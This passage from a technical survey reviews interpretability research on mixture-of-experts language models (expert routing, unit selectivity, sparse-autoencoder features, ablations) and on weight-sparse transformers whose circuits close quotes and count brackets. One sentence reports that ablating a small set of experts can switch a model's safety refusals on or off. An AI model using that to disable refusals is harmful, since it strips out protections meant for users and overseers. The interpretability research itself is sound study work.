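where $\bar p_i$ is the average weight that the router gives expert $i$ over a batch of examples. The loss is zero when all experts have the same average. Language models use other formulas with the same purpose.

Neither training loss depends on whether the experts match human categories. The prediction loss depends on how well the model predicts the next token, whichever experts it uses, and the balancing loss depends only on how much work each expert gets. If cats, dogs, cars and trucks are equally common, two experts can divide them into animals and vehicles, or into "cat or car" and "dog or truck", and the balancing loss is zero either way. The prediction loss may favor one split, but only if that split makes the next token easier to predict.

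### Tasks with a known division of labour

A router's choices are hard to judge without knowing the right ones. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, avoided this problem by generating data from known rules. A hidden variable $c$ selected the rule that connected each input to its answer, so one would expect each module of a trained network to specialize in one rule. The researchers could then compare learned routing with ideal routing and ask whether perfect specialization helps. They used new data at every training step, so a shortage of examples could not explain a failure to specialize.

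They also measured collapse and specialization separately. The distinction matters for language models because a balancing loss prevents collapse but doesn't make modules specialize. Suppose there are four rules and four modules. The routing has collapsed if one module handles every example. If each module instead handles a quarter of the examples from every rule, the load is perfectly balanced, but no module has specialized.

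Nikolic and colleagues tested whether human categories are the best way to divide sketches among experts. They trained a network to compress and redraw sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils, using a separate expert decoder for each group of sketches. Assigning the five experts by category gave an error of 16.6 on new sketches. The error was lower for most numbers of experts when the router learned its own groups, and it reached 15.7 with seven experts.

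Seven decoders have more capacity than five, which may account for some of the difference at the best setting. But some sketches of cats show only the face and others show the whole body, and a cat's face can look more like a human face than like a whole cat. For redrawing sketches, "round face" may therefore be a more useful group than "cat". The learned groups still resembled the human ones, with a correlation of 0.80 between expert and category.

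Nobody has a complete list of the rules behind ordinary text, so if an expert in a language model doesn't match a category, the router may have divided the work badly or the researcher may have looked for the wrong division.

### Which experts the router picks

The most direct approach is to record which experts run on which kinds of text. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (which uses 6 of 64 experts per token, plus two that always run). They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains, such as mathematics and biomedicine. For each domain, they ranked the experts by average routing weight on its questions and kept the top $k$. They then computed the overlap between each pair of lists, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

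This overlap averaged 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that share seven experts have an overlap of $7/9 = 0.78$, and identical lists have an overlap of 1, so two domains typically shared seven or eight of their top eight experts. Two random lists of eight from 64 experts would share one on average. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a core of four experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. Wang and colleagues call such a core a "standing committee" and conclude that specialization is much less common than people believe.

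By default, however, Wang and colleagues read the routing only at the last token of each question. That token is probably the same piece of formatting in every subject of a multiple-choice exam, so similar routing across subjects may partly reflect the shared token. To check that the result did not depend on the exam, they repeated the analysis in DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, sorted into four groups. They again found a core of one to four experts in each layer they list.

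But the core often had different members. Of the fourteen layers listed for the web texts, eight share at least one core expert with the exam results and six share none. A core can therefore stay the same across exam subjects and still change with the kind of text.

An expert that runs on text about every subject may do one job that all subjects need, such as handling the word "the", or separate jobs for different subjects, such as law and chemistry. Routing weights alone don't distinguish these cases.

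### What the units inside an expert respond to

In *The Expert Strikes Back* (April 2026), Herbst, Wermter and Lee examined the units inside experts. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts from grammar, computer code, ordinary text and LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. For each concept, they found the unit whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, and trained a simple classifier on that unit alone. They then gave the classifier up to 64 units. If a model spreads a concept over many units, a classifier using one unit should do much worse than one using 64.

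In the mixture-of-experts models, one unit was often nearly enough. Dense models with a similar number of active parameters did worse, especially with a single unit. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, did better than a seven-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Models that use a smaller share of their experts at once, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B (6%), also did better than Mixtral-8x7B (25%).

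This is good evidence that experts contain more selective units, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Herbst and colleagues used the best layer for each concept and, in mixture-of-experts models, the best expert. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, so it offers far more chances to find a good one than a dense model with one feed-forward network per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens it received. If the router sends an expert mostly tokens with the concept, a classifier can score well by labeling every token positive. For example, if 90% of the tokens have the concept, this gives an $F_1$ score of 0.95.

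Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, published in November, asked which units matter for which subject. They scored each unit by

$$I = \lVert w\rVert\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\,a(t)\big)^2}$$

where $a(t)$ is the unit's activation on token $t$, $p(t)$ is the routing weight of its expert, and $\lVert w\rVert$ is the size of the unit's outgoing weights. They computed the scores for nine kinds of text, including chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, and selected the top 6.25% of units in each layer.

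Across six models, the units selected using two samples of the same kind of text overlapped by 58–74%. The overlap was only 15–24% for samples of different kinds, compared with about 6% for random sets. The router alone could have produced this difference by sending different kinds of text to different experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated what the overlap between two kinds of text would be if every expert ranked its units in the same order for both. It would be 29–49%, well above the observed overlap, so different units within a single expert matter for different subjects.

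Vocabulary explains only part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tokens that occurred in every set of texts, which left between 6 and 11 distinct tokens. The gap between same-subject and cross-subject overlap was still 74–91% as large. The model therefore relies on different units for the same token depending on the surrounding text.

These results suggest that a shared core of experts can still divide labour by subject, because an expert can run on both law and chemistry but use different units for each. Whole experts also specialize somewhat by subject. Of the units that Zhou and colleagues selected for only one kind of text, 66–83% were in 13–23% of the experts. Those experts also received a larger share of the tokens from that kind of text than from the others, by 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B but only 4 in the older Qwen1.5-MoE.

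Some of the divisions, such as the one by format, are not ones a person would list first. For texts on the same subject, multiple-choice questions and open-ended text shared only 35% of their selected units, while two samples in the same format shared 61–67%.

An expert's work can change even when routing is stable. During OLMoE's pretraining, the importance ranking of individual units changed more between successive checkpoints than the ranking of whole experts did. The correlation between unit rankings at the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34. A description of an expert from early in training could therefore be wrong later, even if the router still sends that expert similar tokens.

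### Describing a whole expert

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe each expert in one sentence. They measured an expert's effect on a token as the size of its output multiplied by its routing weight, and showed a language model the 20 passages where this effect was largest. The model wrote a label, and a second run of the model used the label to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where it was not. Most labels had an $F_1$ score above 0.8.

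Many of the labels are narrow. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes rules for role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad subjects such as biology.

As further support, they sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters. This is partly due to their measure, because splitting categories into smaller ones can increase the measured difference between two distributions but never reduce it. The finest clusters would therefore tend to show the largest difference anyway.

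*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, October 2026) gives a reason to doubt that one narrow label is enough to describe an expert. Text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts. As with features and units, the pigeonhole principle means that some experts must handle more than one. If 1,000 topics each went to one of 64 experts, at least one expert would have 16 or more.

The principle doesn't determine which topics share an expert. They could be related, as in a medical expert that handles anatomy, diseases and surgery. Lasy and colleagues argue that they are usually unrelated, and call this superposed specialization. They give two reasons. First, topics that rarely occur together interfere less with each other, as rare features did in Elhage and colleagues' small network. Second, if a batch is mostly medical text, sending it all to a medical expert would leave the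 other experts unused, so the balancing loss pushes the router to spread it out. The second reason applies best to small batches. OLMoE's batches had about four million tokens each, which should cover many subjects.

To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that re-express a layer's activity as a few active features out of many thousands, many of which people can describe. For each expert in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that uses 4 of 32 experts, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted descriptions of the features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single topic, its features should fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6. In the deepest layers tested, the average number of clusters per expert was 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3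 for gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded both to instructions for C and C++ compilers and to names of herbs and spices.

The experts were about a third of the way from random features to a single cluster. But a single cluster is a strict standard, since a subject like medicine could easily span several of the 50. The number of clusters also doesn't show how many features fall in each. An expert with ten features about Java and ten about unrelated things would occupy eleven clusters, even though half its features concerned one subject.

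The two studies also scored their descriptions differently. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so someone who always answered "active" would get an $F_1$ of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15 active passages and 85 inactive ones, which lowers that baseline to 0.26, and accepted a match only if it fitted the context. On this harder test, Herbst and colleagues' labelling method scored 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b, while descriptions that could list several topics scored 0.60 and 0.49.

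So a label based on an expert's strongest effects may be accurate for those cases but miss much of what the expert usually does. The longer descriptions are better but still far from complete. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, the expert was active in only 47% of the passages where the description implied it should be.

### A Java expert, and one for algorithms and fitness

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, also published in November, looked at what experts contribute rather than when the router chooses them. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since that output is a weighted sum, the activation of a feature splits exactly into one term per expert and a constant:

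$$f(t) = \sum_j g_j(t)\; w \cdot u_j(t) + b$$

Here $u_j(t)$ is the output of expert $j$ on token $t$, and $w$ and $b$ are the autoencoder's weights and constant for that feature. Zhuo and colleagues averaged each expert's share of the positive contributions over many texts, and assigned the feature to every expert whose average share was at least a fifth. In layer 30, 62% of features were assigned to exactly one expert.

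The features of some experts clearly belong together:

| Expert in layer 30 | Theme | Share of the expert's features | Share among other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These are recognizable subfields, narrower than "code" or "mathematics", and nobody chose them before training. But these four experts are not typical of all 128. Other labels in the layer include "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" and "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". The language model that wrote the labels had a nine-word limit and instructions to drop the weaker themes if they didn't all fit, so the labels probably understate how many themes the experts combine.

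About 28% of the experts fall into groups that are not subjects, such as punctuation, document structure and names. Computing and mathematics account for another 37.5%. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that this share reflects how much of the training data was code and mathematics, but Qwen has not published the composition of that data. The features are also imperfect, since the autoencoder left a quarter of the variation in this layer's output unexplained.

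The Java expert is still hard to reconcile with an average of eleven unrelated clusters per expert, even allowing for clusters of unequal size. But the two studies used different models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has twice as many experts per layer as OLMoE and four times as many as gpt-oss-20b. Under the pigeonhole argument, clusters should share experts less when there are more experts. Lasy and colleagues cite work by Park and colleagues in which having far more experts made routing easier to interpret. An expert may also contribute mainly to one subject even if the router chooses it for many.

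The pigeonhole argument also applies only to individual experts. OLMoE sends each token to eight of the 64 experts in a layer, and there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose those eight. Each topic could therefore have its own combination of experts, even if no single expert specialized in one topic. The experts would then resemble modules A and B in the four-class network, where identifying an animal required both modules. Lasy and colleagues suggest studying such combinations for this reason.

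### What happens when someone removes a part

The five studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mostly measured different things:

| Study | What it measured | What it found | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Routing weight by subject | The same few experts for most exam subjects | Core experts, in one model |
| Herbst and colleagues | Selectivity of units, and labels for experts | More selective units than in dense models, and narrow tasks | Nothing |
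| Lasy and colleagues | Features that predict routing | Several unrelated topics per expert | No experts |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Features that experts contribute to | Recognizable subfields, some combined with unrelated themes | Nothing |
| Zhou and colleagues | Importance of units by kind of text | Different units for different subjects within an expert | Units, in six models |

Herbst and colleagues describe one of their tests as causal, but it did not intervene on the model. They generated sentences in which an expert should help predict a particular word, such as "room" in "the elephant in the room", and calculated how much each expert's output raised the score of that word. In most cases, the labelled expert was the largest contributor or among the top eight. But only eight of OLMoE's 64 experts process each token, so any expert that runs and raises the score at all is among the top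 eight.

The control sentences were written for other experts. The labelled expert did not run in 80% of these, but an expert chosen at random would be inactive on 87.5% of tokens anyway. The evidence for the labels is instead that the experts consistently ran on the sentences written for them. Showing that an expert is needed for the prediction would require switching it off and checking whether "room" becomes less likely.

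Wang and colleagues switched off the core experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time, and gave those experts' routing weight to the remaining ones. Accuracy on the exam fell from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle one and 3% for a late one. The share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%.

The core experts are clearly important, but this doesn't show that they do the same job in every subject. Removing the experts with the most weight was likely to do damage whatever their role, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare it with removing random or equally busy experts. With the late layer masked, the model was right on only about 5% of the questions it did answer, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Masking therefore seems to have disrupted how the model answers, not just what it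 knows.

Other interventions show that particular experts matter for particular tasks. Lasy and colleagues cite two such studies. Fayyaz and colleagues could reliably turn a model's safety refusals on or off by ablating a small set of experts, and Lasby and colleagues removed half of a model's experts but kept most of its ability to write code. Lasy and colleagues point out that neither result shows that the experts do nothing else. Zhuo and colleagues propose a more specific test, checking whether removing an expert mainly affects the features assigned to it. For the Java expert, that would mean scoring Java, other code and unrelated text separately, and repeating the test with an expert that is used equally often.

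Zhou and colleagues ran the most detailed ablations, although they removed units rather than whole experts. They set the top 10% of units for one kind of text to zero and tested the models on WinoGrande, where the model chooses between two ways to fill a gap in a sentence. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, removing the units for multiple-choice chat text lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 49.2%, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy was 71.6% when they instead removed the same number of units with low importance scores. This comparison shows that the first set of units matters, but not that it matters more for chat than for mathematics.

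Zhou and colleagues' pruning results are better evidence that different tasks need different units. They removed half of the units from the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and tested the model on short Python programming problems. When they chose which units to keep by summing importance over eleven kinds of text, the model solved 4.0% of the problems. When they summed over only the five kinds that involve open-ended writing, it solved 66.8% and still kept 80% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests.

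## Language models trained with sparse weights: how much becomes readable

Mixture-of-experts models save computation by running only a few experts on each token, but the weights inside each expert are dense. Gao and colleagues made the weights themselves sparse. They trained small language models on Python code, forcing all but about 1 in 1,000 weights to zero in the sparsest models, and then looked for the parts responsible for particular behaviours. OpenAI released the work in November 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted it for 2026.

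### Keeping the largest weights

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, typically with eight layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For each token, the model keeps about 2,000 running totals, called channels. Each block reads from some channels and adds its results to others.

Each training step updates all the weights as usual, then keeps those with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still receives the next update, which may make it large enough to keep. The model starts dense, and the share of weights kept falls steadily, usually over the first half of training. Gao and colleagues also allow only a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero, and they try to leave each unit at least four nonzero weights so that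 fewer units go dead.

One component remains dense, a table of how strongly each token predicts the next. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries, more than the number of nonzero weights in the smallest models. But each entry is easy to understand, and with the table in place, the sparse weights don't have to encode common pairs of tokens.

Training keeps weights based only on their size. Like Golechha and colleagues' reward for clustering, this rule does not refer to any concept. In a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the method's main advantage is certainty, because a weight of exactly zero leaves no faint connection that might turn out to matter.

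Gao and colleagues found that, in models of a given total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions of code worse. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both. A wider model can place the same number of connections in more ways, and each unit has fewer of them. The models in this comparison had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights.

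### Cutting out a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In others, it has to tell a `for` loop from a `while` loop, or track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each task, called a circuit. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a unit, a channel inside an attention block, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the running total. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

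The search gives each node $i$ an adjustable number $\tau_i$, which determines whether the node stays:

$$x_i \;\to\; m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar x_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's activation and $\bar x_i$ is its average over the training text, so deleting a node means replacing its activation with that average (mean ablation). The model's weights stay fixed while the search adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimize the task loss plus a penalty for every node it keeps. Because $m_i$ jumps from 0 to 1, it has no useful slope for gradient descent. The search therefore uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead when computing the gradient for each $\tau_i$.

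In most experiments, the circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Gao and colleagues also let each circuit rescale and shift its final scores, and they retuned the search with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task.

They preferred mean ablation to the common method of replacing activations with those from a matching prompt that has the opposite answer. That method gave good scores more easily but missed parts of the circuit. In the variable task, for example, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them cannot reveal the part that copies the name.

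On average, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on its training text. Mean-ablating only the circuit's nodes in the sparse model severely damaged performance on the task. By this test, the circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary. However, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) found that such circuits can misrepresent how the full model does a task.

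Some of the sixteenfold difference comes from how Gao and colleagues count edges. Their search removes nodes rather than edges, so a circuit in a dense model keeps every weight between its remaining nodes, including weights that hardly matter. If ten units read from the same 20 channels, they contribute 200 edges in a dense model but only about 20 in a model where nine tenths of the weights are zero. Gao and colleagues would have preferred to prune edges directly. But anyone trying to understand the dense circuit would have to examine all 200 weights before dismissing any of them, so the sparse circuit does take less work to understand.

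### How a model closes a quotation

The clearest circuit handles quotation marks. Python accepts both `print("hello")` and `print('hello')`, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The model treats `("`, `('`, `")` and `')` each as a single token. At the end of the string, it has to find the opening token, which may be many tokens back, and determine whether it contains a single or double quote.

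An attention block can do this because it consists of many small parts, the heads, that each look back over the text. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. In this circuit, each of these is just one number. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the head computes

$$a_s = \frac{e^{q k_s}}{\sum_r e^{q k_r}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_s a_s v_s$$

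where $q$ is the current token's query, and $k_s$ and $v_s$ are the key and value of token $s$. The head's output is an average of the values, in which tokens with large $q k_s$ count for most.

The model first marks the two kinds of opening token in two separate channels. In the first feed-forward block, one unit detects double quotes and another detects single quotes. Both units write to the same two further channels, with these results:

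| Part | At `("` | At `('` | At other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-quote unit | active | inactive | inactive |
| Single-quote unit | inactive | active | inactive |
| "Is it a quote?" channel | positive | positive | near zero |
| "Which quote?" channel | positive | negative | near zero |

An attention head in layer 10 uses the first of these channels as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the end of the string is a positive constant, so the head attends mostly to the opening quote. It copies the quote's type into a fifth channel at the current token. A positive number there raises the score of `")`, and a negative number raises the score of `')`.

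The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. Two edges run from the first two channels to the units, four from the units to the next two channels, two from those channels to the attention head, and one from the head to the last channel. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that these edges can do the task with the rest of the model removed, and that deleting them makes the model fail.

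The text in between hardly matters. Suppose $q k_s$ is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The quote then gets $e^6/(e^6+9)$, or 98%, of the attention. With 199 other tokens it still gets 67%. If the other tokens have values near zero, this drop in attention weakens the signal but doesn't change its sign, which is enough for the task.

Gao and colleagues checked parts of this description on ordinary code as well as on the task. Replacing the head's query with a constant everywhere raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. Describing the query as constant is thus accurate, though it misses a little of what the query does outside the task. Across the whole training distribution, the fifth channel's input from the attention head was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings.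 They chose this node as a good example, and say that some of the circuit's other nodes respond to more than one thing outside the task.

The two units and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 are few enough for a person to check. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found this circuit by following connections, without knowing the task in advance. That would improve considerably on the methods in earlier sections, most of which started from a list of sub-tasks.

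The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to control a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match the computations of an existing dense model, along with maps that translate activations between the two. They then gave the dense model a double-quoted string, translated the sparse model's representation of "single quote", and added it to the dense model's activations. This made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit for predicting a colon at the end of a line worked less well. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that sparse models could help interpret existing models.

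### Counting brackets by taking an average

The next circuit closes lists. After a flat list such as `[5, 3`, the model should output `]`, and at the end of a list inside another list it should output `]]`. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit as counting nesting depth.

It does this by averaging. Each opening bracket activates a detector, which an attention head in layer 2 reads as its value. The head's query is almost zero, so every token gets nearly the same attention. If $b$ of the $n$ tokens so far are opening brackets, the head's output is roughly proportional to

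$$\frac{b}{n}$$

A second head, in layer 4, compares this number with a threshold. Above the threshold, the model outputs `]]`.

The circuit therefore measures how common opening brackets are. This approximates nesting depth well when the prompts have similar lengths, but the two can differ on other inputs. Suppose the threshold is 0.08. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens gives an average of 0.10, and the model correctly outputs `]]`. Extending the innermost list until there are 40 tokens lowers the average to 0.05, and the model wrongly outputs `]`. A flat list with one opening bracket in 20 tokens also gives 0.05, so the model correctly outputs `]`, but a stray `[` in a preceding comment could raise the average above the threshold.

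Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two failures, then produced both in the full, unpruned model. An unmatched bracket in a comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`. On lists of up to about 70 elements, the probability of the right answer fell as the list grew, along with the activation that carries the average. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

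These predictions are the best evidence that the explanation is useful. Someone who knew only that the circuit "counts nesting depth" would have expected it to handle long lists, but the description of the averaging step correctly implied that it would fail on them. The dense models' failures suggest that they use a similar mechanism but don't prove it, because other mechanisms could also weaken as lists get longer.

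This circuit is much more entangled with the rest of the model than the first one:

| Circuit | Parts in the explanation | Their connections to the rest of the model | How sure Gao and colleagues are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing quotes | 2 units, 2 attention channels | 41 | "confident" |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out | "reasonably confident" |
| Type of a variable | 7 attention channels | 100 | "believe" |

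The bracket explanation leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 units in layer 7. Gao and colleagues removed such parts by hand and strengthened two of the remaining signals to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition, because it treats several nodes as copies of one. To check, they replaced the parts' contributions to the full model with linear functions of the remaining signals. In the two cases, this avoided about 78% and 83% of the loss caused by deleting those contributions. So the omitted parts were mostly redundant, but they also did something the explanation doesn't cover.

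The third circuit tracks whether a variable named `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that place and copies the type forward. Gao and colleagues consider this circuit only partly disentangled, and they doubt that anyone could easily trace it or the bracket circuit without already knowing the task.

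### What remained hard

Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits because they seemed simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. They also pruned and measured the circuits for the other tasks, but the average size of 20 circuits doesn't show how many of them a person could explain. The three explanations show that a person can explain some circuits in a sparse model, but these circuits may not be typical.

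In more complex circuits, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that their models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while sparse autoencoders often have millions of features. Alternatively, they suggest, a small amount of superposition may be the better solution for the model, in which case more width would not remove it.

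A node also does not always have a simple on-or-off meaning. The bracket signal, for example, takes different values outside lists, inside a flat list and inside a nested one, so an explanation has to account for its size as well as its presence. Gao and colleagues tested how much such differences matter by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. The results were noisy, but this restriction generally did less harm to circuits when the model had more nonzero weights. Circuits were smaller, however, when the model had fewer nonzero weights, so a change that improves one measure of readability can worsen another.

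This is one reason to take seriously Gao and colleagues' remark that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. More training also improved the models' predictions but generally made the pruned circuits larger, so the smallest circuits don't necessarily belong to the models that have learned the most.

The main practical obstacle is that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its hardware for dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion on its more flexible hardware. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but think sparse models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones.

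Gao's announcement of the work describes the goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. Even that goal is far off, since the 2025 models lost interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues still listed this loss at larger sizes as an unsolved problem in November 2026. OpenAI also acknowledged that large parts of the small models remained unexplained.

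### One weight at a time

Explaining three hand-picked circuits does not show how much of the whole model is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) addressed this in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* and in a revised version from July 2026. They sampled individual nonzero weights and looked for a short description of when each one matters across the full range of text, rather than on a single task.

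For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at those places and proposed up to 100 short tests, written as Python code. One test for a weight in Gao and colleagues' model, for instance, checks whether the current token is `import` or `from`. The researchers then measured how well each test identified the places where the weight was needed:

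$$r = 1-\frac{L_{\text{match}}-L_0}{L_{\text{off}}-L_0}, \qquad v = 1-\frac{L_{\text{rest}}-L_0}{L_{\text{off}}-L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the intact model's loss, and $L_{\text{off}}$ is its loss with the weight removed everywhere. $L_{\text{match}}$ is the loss when the weight is kept only where the test is true, and $L_{\text{rest}}$ is the loss when it is kept only where the test is false. The recovery $r$ should be high and the inverse $v$ low.

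Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only at matching tokens leaves an increase of 0.0001, $r$ is 0.9. If restoring it only at the other tokens leaves an increase of 0.0009, $v$ is 0.1. The weight counts as interpretable if $r$ is at least 0.75, $v$ is at most 0.25, and the test is true for no more than half of all tokens. The last condition rules out descriptions that succeed by covering almost every token. A test that picked 40% of tokens at random would get an $r$ of about 0.4 and a $v$ of about 0.6, so it would fail. The `import` test got the best possible values, an $r$ of 1 and a $v$ of 0.

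With 100 attempts per weight, some tests will fit the original text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore rescored the best test for each weight on text that the language model had not seen. In the July version, they also repeated this on ten separate samples. About 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from sample to sample in the sparse models, compared with 47% in Pythia-70m, a dense model. Much of the apparent interpretability in Pythia-70m therefore depended on the choice of text.

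They therefore also calculated a stricter, robust rate. It counts a weight only if its score on new text passes the threshold and is also reliably better than that of an uninterpretable weight. The published percentages vary with the strictness of the test:

| Figure | Sparse models | Dense models |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, checked on new text | 17–35% | 5–9% |
| Abstract of the July version | 12–31% | – |
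| Robust rate, July version | 9.6% and 15% | 0.4% and 1.5% |

The abstract's 12–31% must include descriptions that the robust test rejects, since both ends of the range are higher than the corresponding robust rates. The range is a reasonable estimate of how many weights have a short description that usually works, but the robust rates are a better guide to how many descriptions are reliable. The sparse models' relative advantage is also larger with the robust test, where their lowest rate is more than six times the highest dense rate, compared with about twice in the earlier version.

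The 15% comes from Gao and colleagues' code model, and the 0.4% from Pythia-70m, which was trained on a broad mixture of text. Code is more regular than ordinary writing, so the data may explain part of the difference. Drori trained the other two models on the same collection of simple stories, so comparing them is fairer. The robust rate was 9.6% for the model with sparse weights and 1.5% for the one with dense weights.

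The absolute rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. Under the ordinary threshold, switching to a different one changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger models gave higher rates. The ranking of the four networks stayed the same.

Even in the best case, about 85% of nonzero weights had no robust short description. Some of these weights may still be meaningful, because the tests used only the current token and up to eight tokens on either side, and could not express ideas such as "refers to a person". For example, one weight in the quotation circuit helps prevent the model from closing a string too early, so its role depends on whether a string is still open. A weight needs a score of 0.75 to pass, and this one's best score rose from −0.98 with tests limited to the current token to 0.83 with tests that also covered up to eight previous tokens.

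Many weights also have effects too small to distinguish from random variation. The effect of removing one ranged from about 0.001 down to less than 0.000001, and weights with larger effects were more likely to pass. A failure can therefore mean that the weight does several unrelated things, that its single function needs a longer or more abstract description, or that it hardly does anything. It shows only that none of the short tests the method tried was good enough, and someone trying to understand the model would still have to account for that weight in some other way.

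Even a successful description of a weight is limited, because the tests check whether it predicts when the weight matters, not what the weight contributes. Finding that out requires examining the weights together. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this for a unit in Drori's sparse model that, judged by its activations, detects speech verbs such as "said" and "whispered". The unit has 86 nonzero input weights, and they studied the 20 with the strongest effects. Six of these activate the unit on speech verbs, three suppress it on words such as "thought" and "believed", one suppresses it on "would" and "could", seven respond to punctuation, and three respond to narrower patterns. Some of these descriptions failed the test individually, and the effects of the remaining 66 weights were too small to analyse.

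## Readable circuits that do not match the model's computation

Jacob Drori built the story models to check whether the circuits that Gao and colleagues' method extracts describe what the full model does. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, published in February 2026, Drori confirmed that sparse weights usually make circuits smaller and that the circuits look readable. But several of the readable circuits worked differently from the models they came from.

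The pruning search may find a circuit that works differently from the full model. It rewards a circuit for getting the task right with few nodes, after deleting everything else at once. This objective does not compare the circuit's workings with the full model's or test its answers on other text.

### Three tasks in simple English

Drori's four models have two layers and were trained on two billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, with 1.4 million weights. The other three were sparse, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights nonzero, or 0.5 to 1.3 million weights.

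In the pronoun task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. In the indirect-object task, it continues "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", because the pronoun refers to Leo. In the last task, it predicts whether a short sentence ends in a question mark or a period.

On the first two tasks, the sparse models needed smaller circuits than the dense model to reach the same loss. On the question-mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

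The indirect-object circuit shows how readable the results can be. An attention head attends mostly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is, and picks up that name's gender. It passes this to a node that is positive when the first name is female and then lowers the score of "him".

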